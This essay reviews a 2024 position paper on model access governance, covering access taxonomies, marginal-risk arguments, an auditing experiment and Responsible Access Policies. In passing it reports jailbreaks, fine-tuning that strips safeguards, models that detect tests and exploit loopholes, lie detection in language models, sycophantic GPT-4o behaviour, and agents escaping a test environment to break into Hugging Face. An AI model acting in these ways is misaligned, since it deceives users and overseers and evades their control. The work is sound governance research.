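# Model access as a key concern in AI governance: the position of Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson

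## The paper and what it means by model access

Model access is how a person, an organisation or another computer program can use an AI model or look inside it. Developers grant very different amounts of access. A company may let anybody type questions into a chat window, let customers build the model into their own software, let a government laboratory study its inner workings, or put the whole model online for download. Each choice makes some good and bad uses possible, and a few of the choices are very hard to reverse.

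Edward Kembery, Ben Bucknall and Morgan Simpson published *Position Paper: Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* in December 2024. They argued that choices about model access need their own research field, which they called Model Access Governance. Kembery and Simpson wrote the paper under the ERA Fellowship, a programme for research on AI risk. Bucknall was affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research institute.

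Two versions of the abstract differ in how new they make the field sound. In the version on the website of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, titled *The Case for Model Access Governance*, the researchers "propose" a field. In the version listed for SoLaR, the NeurIPS 2024 workshop that took the paper, they "spotlight" an "emerging field", which is also the wording of the full paper. The SoLaR entry is Kembery (2024), *Position Paper*. Its wording seems more accurate, because an appendix to the full paper reviews a good deal of existing work on access, and most of the concepts in the main text come from that work.

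### The technical vocabulary

A language model writes by prediction. It splits text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and at each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into output probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, pᵢ is the probability that the model writes that token next, and T is the temperature, which sets how much randomness to allow. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the token with the highest logit, and a higher T raises the chance of picking another token. Picking tokens according to these probabilities is called sampling. A chat user sees only the sampled tokens, but someone who also gets the probabilities can see which other tokens the model might have written and how likely each was, which gives them much more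 information about the underlying model.

That machinery consists mostly of weights (or parameters), the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, change it and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

An API, or application programming interface, lets people use a model while its weights stay on the developer's servers. The user's software sends requests to those servers and receives responses, so the developer can monitor the traffic, limit it or cut a user off. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. People can fine-tune their own copy of the weights, or they can fine-tune through an API by sending training examples, without seeing the weights.

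Auditors and security researchers often classify model access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, grey-box access adds the ability to see or control some of the model's internals, and white-box access extends this to all of them.

### Earlier work on controlled access

*Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the middle ground between publishing a model and keeping it secret. Under structured access, the developer keeps the model and lets others interact with it in controlled ways. The arrangement has to restrict what people can do with the model and prevent them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the system. The developer keeps the weights to meet the second requirement, since a ban on some use has little effect on a person who can retrain the model themselves.

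The standard example is GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Shevlane, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, describes how OpenAI let researchers and companies send inputs through an API, prohibited certain applications, such as targeted political advertising, and could cut off customers who broke the rules. Much of the appeal is that developers can change course. People often learn a technology's effects only once it is too widespread to withdraw, but developers who still hold the model can narrow or end access if they discover harms. Shevlane also wanted some people to have deeper access than others. Researchers might have special logins, or submit code to run on the model's internals and get back only the results.

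A year later Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, laid the options out in a line. Looking at systems from 2018 to 2022, Solaiman distinguished six levels:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use any part of the system. Google's image generator Imagen was an example.
2. Gradual or staged: OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019, and studied possible harms along the way.
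3. Hosted: people use the model on the developer's servers through a simple interface, as with the image generator Midjourney.
4. API: GPT-3, as above.
5. Downloadable: users can take the model away, but the developer withholds other components, often the training data.
6. Fully open: everything is public, as with BLOOM, a language model from a research community of over 1,000 people.

Towards the open end, outsiders can study and audit a system more easily, and the developer finds it harder to control the risks.

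The third source, Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), is the most technical. They wanted to know how much access outside safety researchers need, so they first listed the kinds of access researchers could request. Their taxonomy, for language models that use the now standard transformer design, has five categories.

| Category | What the user may do | Example |
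|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send inputs and collect outputs automatically, perhaps with probabilities or a choice of sampling method | Running thousands of test questions through an API |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further | Rewarding the model for some kinds of answer and penalising others |
| Inspecting | Read the internals | Viewing activations, the intermediate values that the model computes for a given input |
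| Modifying | Change the internals while the model runs | Setting one part of the model to zero to see what stops working |
| "Meta" | Get further information, or related models | Seeing the training data, or saved versions from earlier in training |

Bucknall and Trager point out that each row of the table doesn't necessarily include the rows above it. A researcher can switch off part of a model and learn something from the result without permission to see the values that were there before. A researcher can also train a small classifier on a model's activations (a "probe", which tests whether some piece of information is present in them) without being able to view the activations directly. So a developer can let researchers modify a model without inspecting it, and can give them some of the benefits of inspection without showing them its internal values.

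### Aspects, styles and groups

Kembery and colleagues draw three elements from this material. A model aspect is something a developer can share: a component such as code or weights, or broader information such as training data or outputs. An access style is a way of providing an aspect, with particular permissions or restrictions. As examples, they use the first four categories in the table, adding that any such list is provisional because future models may support new styles and some aspects do not support all the current ones. An access group is a set of users who get the same treatment because they share needs, permissions, goals or capabilities. They list groups inside the company, governments and their AI safety institutes (public bodies that test models), trusted auditors and industry partners, researchers, and the general public.

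Governing model access means deciding which groups get which styles of access to which aspects, and under what circumstances. Each decision can be written as a triple of group, aspect and style, and a model's access regime is the full set of its triples. The position paper uses the term "access regime" without defining it. A companion paper, *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024), defines it and offers an invented example in which one company gives a safety institute the weights, trusted researchers a fine-tuning API and the public a chat interface.

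A real regime, from June 2026, shows how much work the word "style" has to do. That month Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small set of approved users, among them the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. The company's announcement yields this much of the regime:

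| Group | Aspect | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Outputs | Chat and API. An older model takes over when filters detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation |
| Glasswing partners | Outputs | Use with the cybersecurity filters lifted |
| Selected biology researchers (planned at launch) | Outputs | Use with the biology and chemistry filters lifted and the cybersecurity filters in place |
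| UK AI Security Institute | Outputs | A short testing window for attempts to break the safeguards |
| Anthropic's own scientists | Outputs, at least | Use with protein-design tools in drug research |

(Distillation means training a second model on the outputs of the first.) The arrangement continued after the launch. Anthropic's November 2026 product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, again describes a public and a restricted version of a single model, with separate application routes for security teams and for life scientists.

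Every row of this regime would count as sampling in the 2023 taxonomy. Nobody in the table, except possibly staff, can fine-tune the model or read its internals. The groups differ only in which questions the model will answer for them. Kembery and colleagues' definition of a style covers this difference because it includes usage restrictions, but their examples of styles don't. Someone who recorded only "sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting, modifying" for each group would miss Anthropic's most important access decision.

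### Why neither "open or closed" nor a single scale will do

Public debate about model access has mostly been about "open" and "closed" AI. Kembery and colleagues object that people have used "open source" for many different regimes, and that intuitions from ordinary software may not suit AI models. They also complain that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, had yet to propose an official one for AI. This was out of date on publication, since the Initiative had released version 1.0 of a definition in October 2024. Their broader objection still holds, because even with a strict definition, a two-way label groups a model that nobody outside the company has accessed with one that has a public API and a fine-tuning service.

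A scale of openness with several steps is an obvious improvement, and Kembery and colleagues call such work helpful, but they worry it suggests that usefulness rises evenly from step to step and in the same way in every domain. Neither is necessarily true. Bucknall and Trager found that basic sampling was enough for many tests of model behaviour, while interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model works inside, often required reading and changing the internals. As a model became more open, its usefulness for behavioural tests would rise early and then level off, while its usefulness for interpretability research would stay low for most of the scale and then jump. A policymaker who made a model "one step more open" would therefore help one kind of research a lot and the other hardly at all, and the same could be true of different kinds of misuse.

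This is a little unfair as a criticism of Solaiman, who claimed that audits get easier and control gets harder as releases become more open, but never that the steps along the gradient were even. Solaiman's paper also warns that the gradient leaves out much of the detail in a real release.

A more basic difficulty, which Kembery and colleagues only touch on, is that a scale requires one of any two arrangements to be at least as open as the other. Permissions often can't be ordered this way. In Anthropic's regime, the security partners could ask about cyberattacks but had no special permission to ask about viruses, and the plan for the biologists was the reverse. Neither group has more access than the other, so a single scale can't represent the difference. Solaiman's six levels also put several questions on one scale. Staged release concerns timing, while the choice between hosting, an API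 and a download concerns depth. Solaiman treats the choice of audience (selected users or everyone) as a further decision on top of the choice of depth. Three separate elements are clumsier than a single scale, but they keep these questions separate.

### Where the definitions come under strain

Access to one aspect of a model can reveal another. OpenAI did not release the parameter counts of the GPT-3 versions on its API, but Solaiman notes that outsiders worked them out by running a standard set of tests through the API. Kembery and colleagues cite researchers who recovered part of a commercial model using only queries. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities from its answers, without access to the weights, which is presumably why Anthropic's filters treat it as a danger on a par with cyberattacks and biology. Users can therefore have more access in effect than the stated regime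 gives them, because they can infer some of what was withheld.

Groups given access to a model can also leak it. Solaiman lists sharing passwords, sharing screens and sending the files to a friend as ordinary ways this happens. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

The three elements can still be useful, but no one can assess a style of access in isolation. Kembery and Reed ask companies to pay special attention to what one kind of access reveals about other parts of the model. Kembery and colleagues concede that styles are not always distinct, and they list finding distinct, consistent and precise terms for access as an open problem.

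A developer's own employees are also an access group. On Solaiman's gradient, a fully closed model is a single point however many employees use it, although Solaiman notes that a system can be closed even to most of the developer's staff. Kembery and colleagues include groups inside the company in their list of access groups, and they criticise earlier research for concentrating on the public. This omission has since become more serious. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if a model is too dangerous for broad access, somebody should ask whether it is too dangerous for internal use. The worry is that society gets less warning and less time to adapt when companies do their AI research with strong models and everyone else sees weaker ones.

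*Model access for third parties*, a mid-2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calls the distance between insiders and outsiders the "model access gap" and traces it to five causes. A company may never release a model, or may release it months after its staff began to use it. The public version may carry safeguards that the internal one lacks. Outsiders may be unable to pay for as much use as staff have, and they may lack tools such as fine-tuning. Triples of group, aspect and style capture non-release, safeguards and missing tools well enough. Delay is harder to capture, because a regime described this way is a snapshot and needs a date. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), less than three months passed between Anthropic's decision to limit its first Mythos-level model to a handful of organisations and the public release of Fable 5. A description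 of the regime written at the start of that period would have been badly wrong by the end.

Cost is harder still, because it isn't part of what the developer permits. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) built a framework on this point in *Beyond Release*. They separate availability, meaning whether a developer has released a component, from access, meaning whether people can use it, and they divide access into three axes. Resourcing covers hardware and money. Technical usability covers interfaces, code documentation, licences and the skill a user needs. Utility covers how useful the system is to a given user, including which languages it handles.

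Their figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model from Meta, show how much the two can differ. The model has 405 billion weights, which fill 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. An Nvidia H100, the usual chip for the job at the time, holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000. Running the model therefore takes eleven chips, or twelve if it is to handle its longest inputs, and twelve cost $300,000, not including servers. Storing the weights less precisely, at one byte each, reduces the minimum to eight chips and $200,000. Fine-tuning the entire model takes 3.25 terabytes, about four times the memory needed to load it. Hosted versions of the same model cost $16 per million tokens of output, so $300,000 would have bought nearly 19 billion tokens. A university group can rent hardware by the hour, but if it only wants answers from the model, permission to download the weights adds very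 little to an ordinary API account.

Affordability does not guarantee useful access either. Swahili is not among the eight languages listed in Meta's documentation for Llama 3.1, but it is on the lists for DeepSeek v3 and GPT-4. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly argues that the security debate focuses too much on closed models and too little on human capacity and infrastructure.

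The two papers use "access" in different senses. For Solaiman and colleagues, it is a practical ability. Kembery and colleagues define it as how people "can" interact with a model, but their three elements mainly record what people are permitted to do. Only their definition of a group allows for ability, by mentioning capabilities. Kembery and Reed go further and want companies to estimate each group's skill, time and resources. If those estimates are good, the definitions account for ability as well as permission. A company that only records which groups have which styles of access will overestimate how much a download helps a poorly funded laboratory and may underestimate how much it helps a well-funded attacker.

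The estimates also go out of date. Solaiman and colleagues observe that costs change quickly, and that small models distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning system could already run on a personal computer in early 2025. A developer that offers its model through an API can respond by tightening the terms, but one that releases downloadable weights gives permission once, and the number of people able to run the model can keep growing for years.

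## The argument, premise by premise

Kembery and colleagues argue in three steps that poor decisions about model access could have serious consequences, that experts don't yet know how to make good ones and are unlikely to get them right by default, and that more research would help. The paper gives most of its supporting claims only a few sentences each, so how well the steps hold up depends largely on other people's work, much of it published later.

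### Too much access and too little

Generous access could do harm in three ways. First, it could weaken a model's safeguards. Simple jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, worked on most leading models of 2024. Future models might resist such prompts but not attackers who have deeper access or can read the model's private reasoning, and attackers might use an older, unprotected model to help break a newer one. Second, generous access could let a dangerous model spread. Once anybody can download the weights, a mistake made in one country creates a risk in every country indefinitely. Third, it could prevent governments and developers from seeing how people use a model, because they cannot observe what happens on users' own machines. A release meant to promote openness can therefore reduce what the public knows about how people use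 AI.

Too little access also has drawbacks. People may never develop valuable uses, and control over AI, along with most of the benefit, may go to the few groups with good access. Kembery and colleagues give the example of fine-tuning, which speakers of poorly served languages may need before a model is much use to them. Safety research may also come too late. If current models are fairly harmless and future ones are not, now is the time to learn how models fail. A developer that keeps researchers out for safety's sake may therefore make later models more dangerous.

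Work on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, supports much of this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by over 100 experts, attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones, which is close to what Kembery and colleagues feared from older models. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They also use two OpenAI models to show that open releases are harder to reverse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company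 could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month.

The same researchers say the open release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, add that defenders can run open models on their own infrastructure to look for software flaws, without depending on a few closed providers. They point out that few attackers have the hardware and skill to fine-tune the largest open models. This is only partly reassuring, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for others to use.

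### The objection from marginal risk

None of this shows how much harm a given release would add. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that this is what matters. A chatbot that repeats what Wikipedia says about a pathogen has not made the world more dangerous. Their term is marginal risk, the extra risk that open models create beyond closed models or older technology, and they want anyone who claims that there is such a risk to work through six steps:

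1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show evidence of the added risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They then tried two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, ran on an ordinary laptop and had already been used to harm people. Their cybersecurity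 analysis dates from February 2024 and rests on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, so it is a poor guide to the models of 2026.

The objection is a fair criticism of how Kembery and colleagues argue their first proposition. They describe only harms that "could" happen, and they compare none of them with a baseline. But they cite Kapoor and colleagues, and their open problems include determining the "net marginal uplift" that each style of access gives to attackers of different abilities. The finding that six of seven studies were incomplete also supports their second proposition, that the data are missing, better than most of the evidence they offer for it.

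Marginal risk is an imperfect measure because the baseline moves as new models are released. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier releases because the company could do little after publication. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models already available, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on one test of practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons, and that the other open models did about as well. By that comparison, the release added very little risk. Yet the best models on the test were within five points of the estimated score of human experts. Each developer could truthfully report a small step from the previous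 model while models overall approached expert level.

If Rₙ is the total risk after n releases, one can compare it with the risk after the previous release (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) or with the risk before modern AI (Rₙ − R₀). Suppose every release raises the total by 5%. Each increase looks small, but after ten releases the risk is 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times what it was. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a workshop paper, reviews company policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use.

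Competition makes this worse. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes how some companies' policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that total risk would hardly change. However, a company can easily misjudge a competitor's model, and accidents such as bad medical advice become more frequent as more people use the less protected models. One company that lowers its standards could also lead several others to do so at once.

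Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh benefits against risks, count what society loses when a developer withholds a model, or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The loss from withholding is half of Kembery and colleagues' first proposition, and there is little evidence for it. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found few studies of what open-weight advanced models contribute to the economy. They had to rely on evidence from neighbouring fields, such as an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. The first proposition seems right, but there is good evidence for only some of the harms, and nobody has measured the two sides on a common scale.

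### How uncertain the experts are

Kembery and colleagues find three gaps in what experts know about model access. Experts lack data on the added risks and benefits of each style of access, so they argue from theory. They also rely on poor concepts, chiefly "open source" and the single scale of openness. Finally, their research is too narrow. It concentrates on access for the public and access to weights, with little on company staff, safety institutes or new combinations of access, and it neglects how to weigh risks against benefits when both are uncertain.

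One source that Kembery and colleagues cite for the uncertainty also gives some evidence of agreement. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) reports on a meeting of experts at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute. Its subtitle refers to an "emerging consensus", and it describes the conflict between supporters and opponents of openness as receding. This doesn't refute Kembery and colleagues, because people can agree that they have been asking a bad question without knowing the answer to a better one, but "a lack of expert consensus" was a little too strong.

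Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson are still right on the practical question of when to release what. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard in mid-2025, and noted that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release. At least 12 companies had safety frameworks by November 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, but there were no clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable. A year later, Tse and colleagues wrote that nobody had set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

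Bucknall and Trager's 2023 study is one of the few earlier pieces of evidence that Kembery and colleagues could draw on. In the first of its two parts, Bucknall and Trager collected safety papers published since 2020 by five AI organisations, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and added relevant papers that cited them. For each of the resulting 66 papers, they recorded how the researchers had accessed the models they studied.

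| Research area | Papers | Own organisation's model | API only | Open models | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 25 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Alignment (making models follow users' wishes) | 19 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Robustness (coping with attacks and unfamiliar inputs) | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Nobody in the sample did interpretability or alignment research through an API alone, and almost three quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning. Company researchers used their own organisation's models more often than academics did, in 26 of 37 papers compared with one of 18.

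Published papers can't show which projects people gave up, so the second part consisted of interviews with 12 researchers. Seven, all academics, said that access influenced which projects they took on. One wanted to study how models keep track of words that stand for other words. GPT-4 did this easily, but the open models could barely do it, so there was little point in explaining how they did it. Eight complained of missing information. The paper mentions an author who published explanations for a model's behaviour on the assumption that it had been trained on human feedback, then learned that it had not.

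The study covers only the benefits of access, and only for one group. It started from company publications, which biases the sample towards people with inside access, and the papers record what researchers used, which may be less than they needed. It included only twelve interviews, and its literature search ended in April 2023. It does support the modest conclusion that no single level of access suits all safety research, and it shows that researchers can study the question with a spreadsheet and a few weeks of interviews.

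Kembery and colleagues give three reasons why decisions will probably go badly if nobody intervenes. Companies may have poor incentives, especially where caution conflicts with their duties to investors. Legislation is controversial, and a confused debate may produce no law or a bad one that is hard to repeal. Countries also disagree, so permissive rules in one country undermine stricter rules elsewhere. The policies that let a company match a competitor's weaker safeguards are consistent with the worry about incentives. As for international agreement, the declaration from the Paris AI summit of February 2025 endorsed open-source AI for the public but did not address the specific problems of advanced models, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed it.

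These are good reasons for pessimism, but they do not fit the proposed remedy well. A company that makes bad decisions because caution costs money does not obviously need more information.

### Whether research would help

Kembery and colleagues recognise that research doesn't always make a problem easier. They are hopeful in this case for three reasons: uncertainty is high enough for evaluations to change minds, the necessary institutions already exist, and AI research has a record of influencing policy. Their examples are structured access and compute governance. The latter, which means governing AI through the chips it needs, has reached national legislation. This record shows that researchers can affect decisions, but the paper offers no evidence on whether those decisions improved.

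Some disagreements about access are about values, and facts settle these only sometimes. Suppose a release would bring a benefit B and has a probability p of causing a harm H, and that a decision-maker counts harm w times as heavily as benefit. The decision-maker should approve the release if

B > w · p · H

Let B be 10, H be 1,000 and p be 0.5%, so that p · H is 5. Someone with w = 1 approves the release and someone with w = 3 rejects it, though they agree on every fact. If research shows that p is really 0.1%, both approve, but if it shows that p is 0.4%, they still disagree. Research therefore helps most when it changes an estimate by a lot, and it can never determine w. Tse and colleagues likewise say that different actors will reach different conclusions about the same model because their tolerance for risk differs. Kembery and colleagues concede in an appendix that good governance will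 require "value-driven decisions under significant uncertainty", but their main argument gives this little attention.

Disputes about power are harder still. Kapoor and colleagues object that the developer of a closed model decides alone what behaviour is acceptable, and people who share this objection will still hold it however low the measured risk. Bucknall and Trager acknowledge that giving researchers different tiers of access raises questions about who qualifies, what counts as research and how to decide fairly. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues more sharply that AI risk management is drifting towards technical practices that suit large companies and the experts they employ, without reducing harm enough. Research on access could easily drift in the same direction,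 because the companies control the access it depends on.

Evidence from evaluations may also be weak. Kembery and colleagues' first recommendation is to extend evaluations to more styles of access "despite their shortcomings". They cite two critical papers, including *Reasons to Doubt the Impact of AI Risk Evaluations*, but do not discuss either. Tse and colleagues have since noted that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in them. A developer might therefore widen access because of a good test result that shows only how the model behaves when it detects a test.

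### An experiment on what auditors need

In November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho published research much like what Kembery and colleagues had called for. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* they built a small neural network, called a probe, to stand in for an auditor. They varied the probe's access to the audited model, the number of queries it could use, and its size, which represented computing power. The lowest level of access covered only the model's outputs. Higher levels added its scores or probabilities, and then its hidden layers (the stages of computation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. They ran each combination 64 times on three audit tasks.

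The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people:

Δ = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for person x, and A marks the group. The probe audited 1,650 small classifiers, with 4 to 100 queries per estimate. Extra access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Extra queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for reasonably large probes, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see, and the main difficulty is getting enough of them.

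In the second task, a dishonest developer received a query and sometimes reported the model's answer to a different one. To make the substitution hard to spot, Goyal and colleagues chose a similar input on which the model was about equally confident but gave the opposite answer. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect detector scores 1. Probes given only predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries, so an auditor in this position can't make up for missing access with more data. The model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05.

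The third task was lie detection in four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers used transcripts in which a model judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive, and counted a reply as a lie if the model got wrong a statement that it otherwise answered correctly. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. Its average AUROC was:

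| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts therefore scored higher on average than a probe with thirty times as many transcripts and no hidden layers. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. However, the results differed widely between models. From the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and on Mistral more data could make up for missing layers. An access rule based on one model might be wrong for another.

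The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models gave a different answer because the user had stated a harmful purpose, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Training on more transcripts often made performance on new kinds of lie slightly worse, and more access did the same for some kinds, probably because the probes learned quirks of their training examples. A real auditor doesn't know in advance what kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 is the more realistic figure.

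These results support Kembery and colleagues in two respects. They show that research can replace the intuition that more access is always better with figures for a particular purpose, and they confirm that usefulness doesn't rise evenly from one level of access to the next. But the results also count against treating access as the key quantity. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules for audits specify access, data and computing power together, because a company that refuses to show a model's internals might offer more queries instead. Those queries would be a good substitute in a fairness audit but useless for detecting manipulation. Kembery and colleagues recognised that resources matter, and wanted evaluators to test users with different levels of resources within 12 months, but they left resources out of their definition of access.

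The experiment is narrow. Two of the tasks used toy classifiers with five inputs, and "access" meant only how much of the model the probe could read, leaving out fine-tuning, weights and training data. The method also requires researchers to have every level of access, so the language models were all open-weight. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment on a closed frontier model unless the developer agreed.

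Real audits have constraints that no such grid includes. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Permission to query the model would have helped them, but it would not have given them more time, a free choice of questions or the right to publish what they found.

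## Procedures for deciding who gets access

Evidence about access only makes a difference when somebody uses it to make a decision. Kembery and colleagues therefore address recommendations to evaluators (which test AI models), the companies that build the most advanced models, national governments, and international bodies such as the UN and the OECD. They set deadlines in months, and the dates below count from December 2024, when the paper came out.

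| | By June 2025 (6 months) | By December 2025 (12 months) | From June 2026 (18 months or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Test how each access style affects dangerous capabilities, resistance to jailbreaks and later enhancements | Compare users with different skills and resources | Study long-term trends in enhancements; consider building reversible services such as fine-tuning APIs |
| Companies | Extend safety tests to access styles; promise to grant certain styles only if judged low-risk | Publish criteria for widening, withdrawing and refusing access | Support or fund research, such as incident reporting |
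| Governments | Help safety institutes test access styles; consult companies about regulation | Investigate effects on the economy and cybersecurity | Consider making good practice a legal requirement; consider how to help people who lose access |

International bodies get twice as long for each stage. By December 2025 they should host discussions among member states about governing access on the basis of evidence, and by December 2026 discussions about making companies follow good practice. From December 2027 they should discuss international commitments, such as dividing up evaluation work or making agreements that countries can verify.

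Few of these recommendations are specific enough that anyone could clearly fail to follow them. A government that considers regulation and decides against it has still followed the paper's recommendation, and so has an international body whose discussions produce no result. The main exception is the request that companies publish their access criteria by December 2025. Anyone can check whether a company has done that, and the companion paper describes what the published document should contain.

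### Responsible Access Policies

Kembery and Reed proposed the document in November 2024 and called it a Responsible Access Policy. Leading developers already had safety frameworks, which set out what they would do if a model became dangerously capable. Kembery and Reed objected that these frameworks gave no proper procedure for deciding who could use a model and how. OpenAI's framework, for instance, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for deciding whom to trust.

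Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson propose that a company first test its model with each access style. The tests cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps running without human help. They also cover how easily people can get round safeguards against disinformation and sexual abuse imagery with each style.

The company then profiles its user groups by their goals and abilities, and updates the profiles as people get better at prompting or share software that makes models more capable. Combining the profiles with the test results should show whether giving a particular group a particular style of access would be dangerous or useful.

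The third step is to commit in advance to rules for using this evidence. Some commitments are general, such as granting no access style without a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe enough) and reviewing past decisions as technology changes. More specific commitments set out how the company will run the tests, what result counts as significant, and who is accountable for the decision. The rules cover both roll-forward (granting a group a further access style) and roll-back (taking one away). Kembery and Reed expect advance commitments to make compliance more likely and to help customers know what access they can count on.

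Finally, the company publishes its reasoning. Kembery and Reed suggest a detailed internal policy, a public summary and a short memo for government officials. Each major decision would also get its own report, which would state the circumstances in which the company would change its mind. Stating these is probably the most valuable part, since outsiders could check them against what happens later.

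### The Access Assessment Matrix

To make decisions easy to read, Kembery and Reed suggest a table with four user groups down the side and four access styles along the top. Each cell gets one of three grades: strong evidence that access would be safe and highly beneficial, a need for further research, or evidence that the risks might outweigh the benefits. Suppose a company has built a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Its matrix might look like this (the model and the grades are invented):

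| | Chat | Sampling API | Fine-tuning API | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and safety institutes | Safe | Safe | Safe | More research |
| Trusted auditors and partners | Safe | Safe | More research | Too risky |
| Research community | Safe | More research | Too risky | Too risky |
| Public | More research | Too risky | Too risky | Too risky |

A chat window is enough for checking a few pages of code, while an API would let an attacker scan thousands of programs automatically. Safety institutes get fine-tuning access because they need to find out how easily fine-tuning removes the model's refusals. Even for them, access to the weights is not clearly justified, because somebody might steal their copy.

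The cells are not fully independent, because the bottom right cell would override the other fifteen if the company published the weights. The columns also leave out usage restrictions, which mattered most in Anthropic's June 2026 release. Under Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, anyone may use the company's generally available models to find flaws in their own source code, but filters may interrupt malware analysis unless the user has joined a verification programme.

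By 2025, cybersecurity specialists had developed this kind of distinction into a strategy called differential access, which aims to get AI tools to defenders before attackers. Developers promote access to models with modest abilities, deny access by default to the most dangerous ones, and manage access to those in between. Under managed access, a major operating system maker might get the full model with minimal safeguards. A smaller security firm could use it to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real, but not to plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else would get the model with ordinary safeguards.

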